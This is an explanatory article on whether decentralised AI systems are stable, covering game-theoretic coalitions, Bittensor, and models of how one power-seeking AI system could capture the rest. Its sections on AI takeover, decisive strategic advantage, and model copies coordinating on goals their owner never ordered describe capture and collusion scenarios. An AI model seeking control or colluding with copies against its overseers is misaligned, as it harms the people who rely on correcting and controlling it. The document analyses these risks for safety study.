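# Stability and Collusion in Decentralised AI Systems

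## Decentralised AI systems and the argument that they are unstable

A decentralised AI system is a set of participants in which no single participant has final control over the others. A participant is an AI agent or the person, firm or state behind it. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that acts on its own towards a goal, such as by trading, negotiating, writing code or operating a computer. The companies and governments competing to build advanced AI form a decentralised system, and so do the agents that interact on the open internet.

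Decentralised AI systems are often considered unstable because a strong participant, or a secret group of participants, may gain by taking over, and no central authority exists to stop them. Here, "stable" means only that no participant or group is both able and motivated to overturn the system. Network designers often take the opposite view of decentralisation. FEE's republished essay *what does decentralization really mean* lists the usual reasons for decentralising a network, including that a network of many separate components is unlikely to fail by accident and that an attacker has no sensitive central point to strike. The first reason is weaker when the components are agents built on one model, because they all share the model's flaws. Correlated failure occurs when many participants fail in the same way at once because they share a model, training or environment.

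### Control and computation

Computer scientists have no agreed definition of decentralisation. In *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) attribute much of the problem to confusing it with distribution, the spreading of components over many machines. Their main example is federated learning, in which many devices train a model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a central server, which combines them. Every device depends on that server, and whoever runs it controls the outcome, but much of the literature calls the arrangement decentralised because the data stay with their owners. Stability depends on who holds authority, which *Distributed Trust Through the Lens of Software Architecture* (2023) rightly separates from where data and computation are located.

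The distinction matters in practice when large models are trained. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) contrasts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centres under its own coordination, with INTELLECT-1, for which many contributors pooled their processors over ordinary internet connections. A government could halt the first kind of run by ordering one company to stop. A true peer-to-peer network, in which the machines check each other's work and admit newcomers without anyone's approval, would have no obvious party to order. People in the field call this the "no off-switch" problem. It was still partly hypothetical when Kryś and colleagues wrote in mid-2025, because no training protocol was yet fully decentralised.

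A network may have thousands of nodes and still be centralised if one owner manages them all. *SoK* (Dricot and Pereira, 2018) therefore adopts a definition of decentralisation based on trust, in which several authorities control different components and no authority has the full trust of all the others.

### Where decentralised AI systems occur

The largest setting is the world, with its rival AI firms and the states that host or own them. Writers call a world multipolar when several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power, and unipolar when one dominates. Firms are subject to national law, but no authority has the means to compel states.

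Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, distinguishes closed teams, which a designer builds for one task, from open systems, in which agents with competing objectives share an environment such as a market or a message board. Agents in open systems mostly communicate in free-form language, which leaves room for secret messages that a rigid interface would exclude. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes the default path as the accidental growth of an agent economy with porous borders to the human economy, and adds that closing those borders would require coordination that is hard to achieve. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that general intelligence might first appear as "patchwork AGI", a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. In that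 case, the party most able to take over might be a group that nobody set out to build.

In a third setting, a protocol, a fixed set of rules that software carries out, determines who gets paid and whose vote counts. The largest example is Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own token, TAO, for producing AI services. In *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, Maymin (2026), who co-owns a project on the network, describes 128 subnets, each with up to 256 participants and devoted to a task such as image generation. Miners do the task and validators score their work. Every 12 seconds the network mints new tokens, of which 41% go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the owner of the subnet.

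Validators' scores are weighted by stake, the quantity of tokens that they or their backers have locked up. This guards against Sybil attacks, in which someone registers many false identities to gain influence, because splitting a stake among many identities doesn't increase it. But it also gives wealthier participants more influence. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) found that in over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a 51% majority of the stake. The data end in February 2025, just before a major rule change, so the figure may not describe the network now. It does show that control can be highly concentrated even in a system with thousands of machines and no formal head.

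Copies of a model inside one laboratory do not fit neatly into any of these settings. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, note that software is easy to duplicate and that one owner may well deploy many agents on a single job, either for speed or in case one fails. The owner formally has final control, but the copies may start to coordinate on something the owner never ordered, and they may be able to do so without communicating. Hammond and colleagues discuss how an agent facing a near-copy of itself could reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so if it cooperates, the other will too. Copies that coordinate in this way form a decentralised system inside a centralised one until the owner notices and acts.

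### Equilibria and coalitions

In game theory, the standard test of whether an arrangement is stable is whether it is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Because the test considers only one player changing strategy at a time, passing it does not guarantee stability against a coalition, a group of participants that act together, openly or secretly, for good or ill.

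Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives a small game that makes the gap plain. Each player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each receives 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two receive 2 and everyone else receives nothing. Any other result leaves everyone with nothing. With three players, A, B and C, the payoffs are these:

| Who picks 1 | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
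| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Any pair that switches together doubles its payoff and leaves the third player worse off. With ten players the damage is larger, because the pair gets 4 in total, whereas the whole group had shared 10.

After A and B move, the new position is also an equilibrium, and it is more stable than the equal split, which any pair could overturn. C gains nothing by switching, and neither A nor B gains by defecting, which means breaking an agreement for private advantage. No larger group can change its choices so that all its members gain. Not every game has this structure, but the argument for instability assumes that the contest for control of AI does.

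Halpern calls an equilibrium k-resilient if it withstands coalitions of up to k players, and t-immune if up to t players can behave in any way without leaving the others worse off. His example is a negotiation in which everyone receives 2 if all stay at the table, while anyone who leaves receives 1 and those who remain receive nothing. No coalition has a reason to walk out, but one faulty or eccentric player can do so and leave the others with nothing. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may do anything, including telling different lies to different participants. A decentralised system has to cope with Byzantine participants and with the narrower category of rogue participants, which break the rules to gain power or advantage, either in pursuit of their own goals or on their owners' orders.

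### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40.

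Conflict covers cases in which agents with different objectives miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. It includes war and the slow ruin of a shared resource. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in GovSim, a set of simulations in which agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time, though newer models may do better.

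Collusion is unwanted cooperation in which some participants work together, usually in secret, breaking the rules and harming the others or the people the system serves. The classic case is firms jointly holding prices above the competitive level. Hammond and colleagues point out that the definition has to be slightly broader for AI agents, because it can be hard to ascribe intent to a pricing program and existing law may not forbid what it does.

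Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at modelling one another. They do not predict this for conflict and collusion, where the agents' own objectives work against the outcome people want and greater ability may make the problem worse. These two failures are also the ones that can lead to capture, in which one participant or coalition gains control that the others cannot reverse. A single participant can gain this control by overpowering its rivals in a conflict. A coalition that takes over from within will often have colluded first, although it may also act openly.

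### The argument for instability

Put together, the argument has three premises.

1. No authority stands above the participants that can enforce agreements among them.
2. At least one participant or coalition would gain by taking over.
3. Capture is permanent, while decentralisation has to survive every year.

The lack of an enforcer fairly describes relations between states. It describes an open population of agents less well, because the people who run the agents are subject to courts and police, and in a network such as Bittensor the protocol performs some of an enforcer's functions. Theory gives limited support to the idea that a decentralised system can replace a central authority in this way. Halpern reports a result of Abraham and colleagues on games in which a trusted mediator passes messages between players. If there are more than 3k + 3t players, they can reproduce the mediator's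 effect by talking among themselves, even if k of them collude and t are Byzantine. With one colluder and one Byzantine player, this requires at least seven players. The result supports replacing a mediator's advice, but it doesn't cover an enforcer's power to punish.

Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* (2016), an essay on how one AI system might come to control everything, gives the fullest account of the gains from takeover. Hoffman argues that the strong do not simply take everything from the weak today because conquest takes a lot of effort, and because the most important resource is often the other person, and enslaving people destroys most of that value. An AI system might avoid both problems. It could copy itself onto the computers it seized and use them as well as their former owner did. Conquest would then be worthwhile whenever the expected gain exceeded what the same effort could produce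 elsewhere.

The first of Hoffman's paths is smooth progress, in which a leading project improves its own software, trades, attracts the best researchers or seizes resources, and keeps its advances to itself so that its lead compounds. If projects sell or leak their advances instead, the others keep up and the world stays multipolar. A new algorithm, a financial windfall or control of many hijacked machines could upset that balance by giving one project a sudden gain. An arms race could also upset it. A participant that would be content with trade has reason to race once it believes a rival might win everything, and a single over-optimistic rival is enough to start the race. This is the most troubling part of the account, because the premise about gain then holds even if no one wants domination for its own sake.

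Hoffman acknowledges that participants may deter or prevent a seizure of control by punishing it jointly, suppressing a front-runner if they spot it in time, or rigging their own assets to become useless to a conqueror. He puts no probabilities on any of this. He also assumes that advanced AI systems behave as though they maximise some objective and seek resources to do so. In a comment on the essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt observed that a system might value not seizing control, which would remove its incentive to seize it.

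The claim that capture is permanent goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. He thought one would more likely than not form eventually, and cited the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international bodies. This is thin evidence, since many empires have also broken up. Hoffman states that singletons are always stable, but Bostrom wrote only that one "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it block every internal challenge.

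A singleton can form without anyone seizing control. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a moral code that spreads because each newcomer benefits from adopting it. Predicting that multipolarity will end is therefore a weaker claim than predicting a takeover. Bostrom also warned that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket", which is relevant to whether central control is any safer.

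### What the arithmetic assumes

The force of the third premise comes from compounding. If the chance of capture is p in each year, the chance that a system is still decentralised after t years is (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>. Nobody has measured the true rate, so the rates here are illustrative. At 1% a year, the chance that the system is still decentralised after a century is about 37%, and capture becomes more likely than not after 69 years. At 2%, the figures are 13% and 35 years. Even at 0.1%, the chance falls to 37% after a thousand years.

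The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of the system falling is constant. If that chance rises, as it might while AI systems grow more capable and their leads widen, the outlook is worse. If it declines fast enough, the chance of long-run survival need not tend to zero. Suppose the yearly chance starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth of its value each year as defences improve. The yearly chances then add up to about 20% over all future time, and the system has roughly an 82% chance of never falling. The argument therefore has to show that the danger will persist, as well as that it exists today.

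The argument also assumes that recovery is impossible. Dricot and Pereira treat decentralisation as a property that a system has only at a given point in time, and can lose if its authorities collude or all but one disappear. Their example is XMPP, a chat network of many independent servers, on which Google became the most prominent operator. Google left in 2013. The rest of the network survived, but people on other servers had to open Google accounts to keep talking to friends who used Google's service.

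Some decentralised systems can recover from a takeover. In open-source software and on public ledgers, dissenters can fork the project, which means copying it in full and continuing under different rules. Dricot and Pereira show that if every user can belong to both branches after a split, then users can withdraw their trust from any authority at any time. A takeover then lasts only as long as users tolerate it, so it falls short of capture. The possibility of recovery changes the long-run outcome considerably. With a 1% yearly chance of takeover and a 5% yearly chance of recovery, the system spends about five-sixths of its time decentralised in the long run. Forking works because code and records are easy to copy, unlike data centres and armed forces. The assumption of no recovery therefore fits a contest between states much better than it fits a token network.

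## How one participant can overpower the others

A single participant can capture a decentralised system if it can disable the others before they can stop it. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) describes the best-known version of this for AI. A project builds the first AI system that can improve itself, and the system improves so quickly that it can cripple rivals that were only slightly behind. Writers call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. How large the lead must be depends partly on timing and partly on how much a difference in strength affects the result of a fight.

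### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of the timing in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of how likely a unipolar outcome is once at least one power-seeking AI system exists. In the model, two AI systems emerge one after the other. The leader tries to attack and the follower tries to defend itself. Four durations describe the race:

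- **Takeoff time (TT)** runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it acts on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
- **Lag time (LT)** is the gap between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- **Attack time (AT)** is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT)** is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and put up a defence.

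An attack permanently disempowers any rival that has no defence in place, and always fails against a rival that has one.

Suppose the clock starts when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can strike after TT + AT at the earliest. The follower starts later by LT, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The leader therefore wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels, which leaves

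AT < LT + DT.

A slow takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally, so it doesn't help the follower. This is surprising, because many people expect a fast takeoff to favour a single winner. The result assumes that both systems take the same time to take off. If the follower took longer, perhaps because its developers had accepted some loss of capability to make it safe, the difference would add to its lag.

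Bostrom argues that the shape of the takeoff matters too. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence while its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model leaves this out because it includes only who acts first, not how strong each system is when it acts.

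The winning condition can also be written as AT − DT < LT, which shows more clearly how much the model favours the leader. The follower survives only if it can defend faster than the leader can attack, by a margin larger than the lag, so if attack and defence take equally long, the follower loses however small the lag is.

Slowing both attack and defence helps the follower if the lag between projects stays the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the attack time is 100, the defence time is 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins because its attack is ready at 100 and the follower's defence at 101. If scarce resources make attack and defence both take 50% longer, the attack is ready at 150 and the defence at 126, so the follower survives. Conversely, if AI speeds up attack and defence but the lag stays the same, a lag that was once harmless can become decisive.

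### Estimating the leader's chances

Nobody knows these durations for real systems, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to turn uncertain guesses into a probability. The simpler way uses only the order of the three durations that matter. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, because one of them alone is then enough. Ignoring ties, there are six possible orders. Their example is someone who expects the lag to last months, expects attack and defence to take days, and thinks defence will take about half as long as attack:

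| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | 0.70 | Yes |
| LT, DT, AT | 0.20 | Yes |
| DT, AT, LT | 0.01 | Yes |
| DT, LT, AT | 0.01 | Yes |
| AT, LT, DT | 0.04 | Only if LT + DT exceeds AT |
| AT, DT, LT | 0.04 | Only if LT + DT exceeds AT |

The four orders in which the leader is certain to win have a total probability of 0.92. This is a lower bound on the leader's chance of winning, since it may also win in the last two rows, for instance if the attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 and the defence takes 5. The figure is not a forecast, because 0.90 of it comes from the two orders in which the lag is longest, so it mostly restates the guess that lags last months and attacks take days.

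The other method gives each duration a probability distribution. If the three are independent and normally distributed, the leader's margin, LT + DT − AT, is also normal. Its mean is the sum of the first two means minus the third, and its variance is the sum of all three variances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two examples, which work out as follows, with standard deviations in brackets and the unit taken to be days:

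| LT | AT | DT | Leader's margin | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 (3.3) | Almost 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 (4.4) | 0.003 |

The margin is 17 standard deviations above zero in the first row and 2.75 below zero in the second. In the second row, raising the average lag from 15 days to 27 would give the leader an even chance, and raising it to 39 would give it a 99.7% chance. The very low figure in the table also depends on the small standard deviations guessed for the lag and the attack time. If both were 10 days instead of 3, the same averages would give the leader about a 20% chance.

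Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the leader will usually have the advantage. They cite research on cyberattacks that finds offence easier than defence, at least when both sides invest little. They are less definite about the lag between the leader and its rivals, which should shrink as more projects compete but grow if capabilities advance in unpredictable jumps.

### When the leader would attack

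The simple model makes eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop the first four in later versions and discuss the rest more briefly.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| Both systems act as soon as they can | The leader may hold back if failure is costly |
| The leader can only attack and the follower can only defend | Very little, since the follower's own attack works only if LT + AT < DT |
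| Each system knows which of them is ahead | Both have more reason to defend |
| There are only two systems | The leader has to defeat every rival |
| Timing alone settles whether an attack succeeds | Relative strength matters, and so does the shape of the takeoff |
| There is only one round | Later rounds might matter, which the paper leaves to future work |
| Neither system knows what the other has chosen | The leader has to consider how the follower will react |
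| The systems cannot bargain | Gains from trade may make peace more attractive |

Without the first assumption, the leader can't be certain that an attack will succeed. Let V be the value of victory to the leader, N the value of not attacking and F the value of a failed attack. The leader attacks if its chance of success is greater than (N − F) / (V − F). For example, if V is 10, N is 2 and F is 0, the leader attacks if its chance of success is above 20%. If retaliation lowers F to −30, the chance must be above 80%. If a failed attack would leave the leader no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success is enough.

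The penalty for failure therefore matters a great deal, and it can come from lost trade, the target's retaliation or other participants acting together. The follower's decision is easier. Its worst outcome is being undefended when an attack comes, so it will nearly always defend if it has any chance of finishing in time.

Uncertainty about which system is ahead also discourages attacks. A system that may be second is less likely to succeed, and attacking could leave it undefended when the real leader strikes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest limiting what AI systems know about each other's capabilities. The usual advice in international relations is the opposite, because better information is supposed to help rivals reach a bargain. Limiting information makes sense only if a bargain is impossible.

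Extra rivals make a complete takeover harder, because the leader has to divide its resources and beat each one in time. A leader with a 92% chance of beating each of ten rivals would have a 43% chance of beating all ten if the results were independent. But if the rivals' failures were correlated, so that one attack worked on all ten, the chance would stay close to 92%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend variety among AI systems as well as larger numbers, though they warn that both could make the systems harder for people to control.

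The assumption that the systems cannot bargain is the most questionable. War destroys resources, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing in advance to the division that war would have produced. The political scientist James Fearon argued that rational parties may fight anyway because they may gain by misrepresenting private information, or because they may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both reasons apply here. If the follower makes concessions to avoid war, the leader becomes stronger and can still attack later. This argument is more persuasive for states than for companies, because courts can enforce companies' contracts.

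### How investment changes the balance

The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that a technology's balance changes with how much both sides invest. In many cases, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

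Their model of cyberattacks shows why. Suppose a piece of software contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and patches D. The attacker can use only the ones that the defender missed, so on average it has A × (N − D) / N usable vulnerabilities, where neither A nor D can exceed N. If N is 10, the formula gives these results:

| Found by the defender | Usable, if the attacker makes the same effort | Usable, if the attacker makes twice the effort |
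|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few vulnerabilities, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can still exploit most of what it finds. Once the defender has found nearly all of them, the attacker has little left to exploit. The last column matters most for whether one participant can overpower the rest. Doubling the attacker's effort roughly doubles its opportunities at first, but adds none once the defender has found every flaw.

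Ground invasions follow the same pattern in a second model. An attacker can concentrate its troops at a few points while the defender has to spread out, so small armies favour the attacker. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's illustration, the front has ten points, each with room for one unit, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage at a point to break through. Their formula implies that 1.2 of the attacker's units get through if each side has two, but none do if each side has five.

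Defence catches up in this way only if a full defence at any one point stops the attack there and the defender has enough resources for a full defence at every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. If both sides double their missiles, the number of hits also doubles.

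Software doesn't always meet the conditions either. The model assumes that nobody introduces new vulnerabilities during the contest, but a defender who keeps adding code can introduce them and may never catch up. The defender benefits, however, if both sides use similar tools and find the same flaws. Both models also treat a conflict as a single round.

These results weaken Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for expecting the leader to win. The evidence they cite for quick attacks applies mainly when investment is low, and rival AI developers could invest heavily in defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe also measure how much each side achieves with its resources, deliberately setting aside the advantage of moving first. An attack that needs few resources may still be slow, and the defence against it may already be in place even if it took many resources to build.

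A move from offence to defence may also be dangerous while it is happening. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of two states in which an intermediate offensive advantage is the worst case, because the states need heavy armaments to deter attacks and the wars that do occur are large.

### Strength and the odds of winning

A contest success function is a formula that takes each side's investment and gives the chance, or the degree, of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model contains an all-or-nothing version, in which the leader wins for certain if it is early enough and otherwise fails. Economists who study conflict usually prefer a function in which the weaker side always has some chance. In the most common form, two sides with strengths a and b fight, and the chance that the first side wins is

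a<sup>m</sup> / (a<sup>m</sup> + b<sup>m</sup>).

The exponent m is called decisiveness, and it controls how much an advantage in strength is worth. The stronger side's chances are:

| Ratio of strengths | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 51% | 52% | 57% |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99.9% |

A participant that is 10% stronger than its rival has only slightly better than even odds of winning, even when m is 3. A narrow lead is decisive in one fight only if m is very high or the leader strikes before its rival can respond. It can also become decisive by growing over several fights.

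### When a lead runs away

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) used decisiveness to work out when a system without a ruler can last. He defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each participant divides its effort between producing things and fighting over them. In a book chapter of the same title, Hirshleifer (2009) included gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and international struggles over resources among his examples, and insisted that anarchy can be stable and is different from chaos.

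Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only under two conditions. Decisiveness must be low enough that fighting has strongly diminishing returns, and every participant's income must stay above the minimum needed to survive. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) puts the limit on decisiveness in Hirshleifer's model at one.

Suppose two participants fight repeatedly, each putting the same share of its resources into fighting. After each round, they divide all the resources in proportion to their chances of winning. If their resources start in the ratio r, the ratio after one round is r<sup>m</sup>, so m = 1 is the dividing line between leads that shrink and leads that grow. With m at 0.5, a lead of 2 to 1 shrinks to 1.41 to 1, then 1.19, then 1.09, and eventually disappears. With m at 1, it stays at 2 to 1. With m at 3, it grows to 8 to 1 and then to 512 to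 1, so after two rounds the leader holds 99.8% of the resources.

The leader's winnings from one fight add to its strength in the next, so when decisiveness is above one, even a tiny initial lead keeps growing. The amount at stake in each round affects only how fast it grows. If the participants fight over a tenth of the total each time, with m still at 3, a leader that starts with two-thirds of the resources needs 14 rounds to pass 90%. Smaller stakes give the others more time to notice and respond.

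AI may be unusually prone to this if, as Hoffman argued, an AI system could make full use of the computers it seized. The income condition could also fail for AI developers, since a company that can't pay for its next generation of models may drop out without anyone attacking it.

In Hirshleifer's account, anarchy can break down into hierarchy, which has a single winner and corresponds to capture. It can also break down into "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as with fish feeding in the open sea.

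Hirshleifer treated each participant as a single actor. Hausken studied contests between groups whose members have to be persuaded to contribute, because each would prefer to let the others fight. Unlike Hirshleifer, he concluded that the balance of fighting and production can be stable even when decisiveness is above one, although it becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises. Companies and states are groups in this sense. Many AI copies with one shared goal would be closer to Hirshleifer's single actor, so replacing staff and soldiers with AI could remove a source of stability.

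### Why a lead may not lead to dominance

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, answers the main arguments that one AI system will dominate. Wu accepts that an AI system could avoid some weaknesses of large human organisations, such as disloyal employees and slow communication, and therefore expand efficiently and keep its methods secret. But rivals can still make the same discoveries independently, especially when they start from the same published science, and some may develop in secret so that the leader doesn't know whom to attack.

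Wu also questions whether an AI system would try to dominate at all. Power is useful for many goals, but the best plan for a system with several competing objectives might not involve controlling the world. This is possible but offers little protection, because only one capable system has to seek control, and its owner might seek control even if the system does not.

Wu's argument about time is stronger. A breakthrough takes a while to become usable power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. Competitors can use the interval to make the same discovery, and they need only enough power to resist. Wu claims that gaining enough power to resist usually takes less time than gaining enough to dominate.

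In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, this is the claim that defence time is shorter than attack time, but their model shows that it must be shorter by more than the lag. The nuclear case is also weak evidence about what a leader could do. The United States did not attempt conquest in the several years before the Soviet Union tested a bomb, so its failure to dominate partly reflects a choice. AI may also shorten the interval between a discovery and its use, since new software needs no factories if the computers to run it already exist.

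Diminishing returns are the other main reason to expect several AI systems to survive. Wu suggests that a leader may hit a bottleneck while its rivals catch up. Millidge thinks a world with many AI systems is more likely than a world with one, and expects returns to grow less than proportionally with intelligence. Millidge adds that hardware limits how fast a system can improve itself and that competitors are close together.

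Diminishing returns could change the outcome of the repeated contest above. Suppose strength is proportional to resources raised to the power k, where k is below one if returns diminish. A resource ratio of r then becomes r<sup>km</sup> after a round of fighting, so a lead grows only if km is greater than one. With m at 1.5 and k at 0.5, km is 0.75 and the lead shrinks, even though fighting is decisive enough to violate Hirshleifer's condition. With m at 3 and the same k, km is 1.5 and the lead grows. Nobody has measured k or m for a contest between advanced AI systems, so the models cannot settle whether such a lead would grow or shrink.

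## How coalitions form and when they turn on their members

A participant that could beat each of its rivals separately may still lose to several of them together. Coalitions can therefore protect a decentralised system, but a coalition strong enough to stop a takeover may also be strong enough to carry one out. Much depends on what its members expect to happen to them after they win.

### Dividing 100 units by majority vote

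Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have 100 units to divide, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. If they start with equal shares, A and B can do better by taking 50 each. C then has nothing to lose and can tempt A away with a larger share, which leaves B looking for a partner:

| Who agrees | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
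| A and B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A and C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B and C | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both agents in each new pair gain from the change, but the last row is the same as the second, so the bargaining can repeat forever.

In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on. The core of this game is empty, and Narahari's lecture notes *The Core* (2012) prove this for any amount. For no pair to be able to improve on a division of 100 units, each pair must already receive at least 100 between them. Adding up the totals for the three pairs counts each agent twice, so the three shares must total at least 150, which is more than the 100 units available.

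If all three agents together could produce 150 units while a pair could still secure only 100, a split of 50 each would be in the core. A decentralised system is therefore safer when excluding a participant destroys value. In a large group, the loss must be large. With 101 agents and simple majority rule, the whole group would have to produce about 198 units to be safe from a majority that could secure 100.

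A veto also produces a stable division, but a less attractive one. If every winning pair must include A, the only division in the core gives A everything. If B held even one unit, A and C could take it and share it.

A division may still last when the core is empty. Narahari, following the game theorist Roger Myerson, gives two reasons why agents might turn down a better offer. They may have a binding agreement that they can't leave without their partners' consent. Or, if nothing is binding, they may fear that the next round of bargaining will leave them worse off.

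### Coalitions without binding promises

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies societies whose institutions cannot enforce political promises. Each individual has a certain amount of power, and a ruling coalition decides how to distribute resources. The coalition must be strong enough to defeat any alternative, and it must not contain a group that could break away and become the new ruling coalition.

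Suppose agents A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. A group can remove the rest if it has more than half the total power of the agents still present, and the members of the ruling coalition share resources in proportion to their power. Any two agents outweigh the third, as in a majority vote. But if A and B remove C, B has 4 of the remaining 7 units of power and can remove A. A foresees this and refuses to join. The same reasoning rules out the other two pairs, because the stronger partner could always remove the weaker one. No agent can remove the other two alone, since that would take more than 6 units of power, so all three stay.

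Now add D, with a power of 10. The total is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11:

| Coalition | Combined power | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| D alone | 10 | Too weak to win |
| Any two of A, B and C | 7 to 9 | Too weak to win |
| A, B and C | 12 | They remove D and remain together |
| D and one other | 13 to 15 | D removes its partner |
| D and two others | 17 to 19 | D removes both partners |
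| All four | 22 | A, B and C can remove D |

D is the strongest agent but still loses, because no other agent can safely join it. Even if B and C both joined, D would hold 10 of the coalition's 19 units, enough to overpower them. D's strength helps it only if it has more than 12 units, because it could then remove the other three agents without partners.

A, B and C stay together because, although any two of them could remove the third, the remaining pair would then break up. Acemoglu and colleagues' definition implies more generally that a coalition lasts when every smaller group that could take it over would itself break up.

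When agents have nearly equal but not identical powers, the rule makes a ruling coalition's stability depend on its size. A pair breaks up because one partner is slightly stronger. A group of three is stable because any pair that took over would then break up. Groups of four, five or six are unstable because three of their members can take over and then stay together. A group of seven is stable again, because a majority needs at least four members and no group of four, five or six would last.

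| Agents at the start | Agents in the ruling coalition |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 3 |
| 7 to 14 | 7 |
| 15 to 30 | 15 |

Losing one participant can set off further losses. If one of seven nearly equal agents shuts down, three of the remaining six can remove the other three. Tiny differences in power also affect which group sizes are stable. If all agents are exactly equal, neither member of a pair can overpower the other, so pairs are stable but groups of three are not. Identical AI copies running on identical hardware could come close to this case if each still pursued its own separate interests.

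Voting on the rules can also favour small groups. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) examines which voting rules survive when people use the current rule to decide whether to replace it. Under a pessimistic assumption about how voters judge the alternatives, and with ties going to the status quo, the surviving rules are dictatorship, majority voting among three members, and a "quasi-dictatorship" in which every winning pair includes the same voter. Where the paper's classification is complete, no other rule survives, which rules out simple majority voting among five or more voters.

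The example of 3, 4, 5 and 10 makes the very strong assumption that the side with more power always wins. The contest success function from the previous section instead gives A, B and C a 12 in 22 chance of beating D when decisiveness is 1. A would receive a quarter of the resources after a victory, so its expected share from fighting is 3/22, about 14%, which is exactly what it would have if all four shared resources in proportion to power. When decisiveness is 3, the chance of victory rises to 63% and A's expected share to 16%. The attackers gain on average from a takeover only if decisiveness is above 1, and losses from fighting increase the decisiveness required.

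### Coalition-proof equilibrium

In economics, *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) considers players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. Any meaningful agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, so each player must want to keep to it. A Nash equilibrium can fail this requirement, because a coalition may still overturn it.

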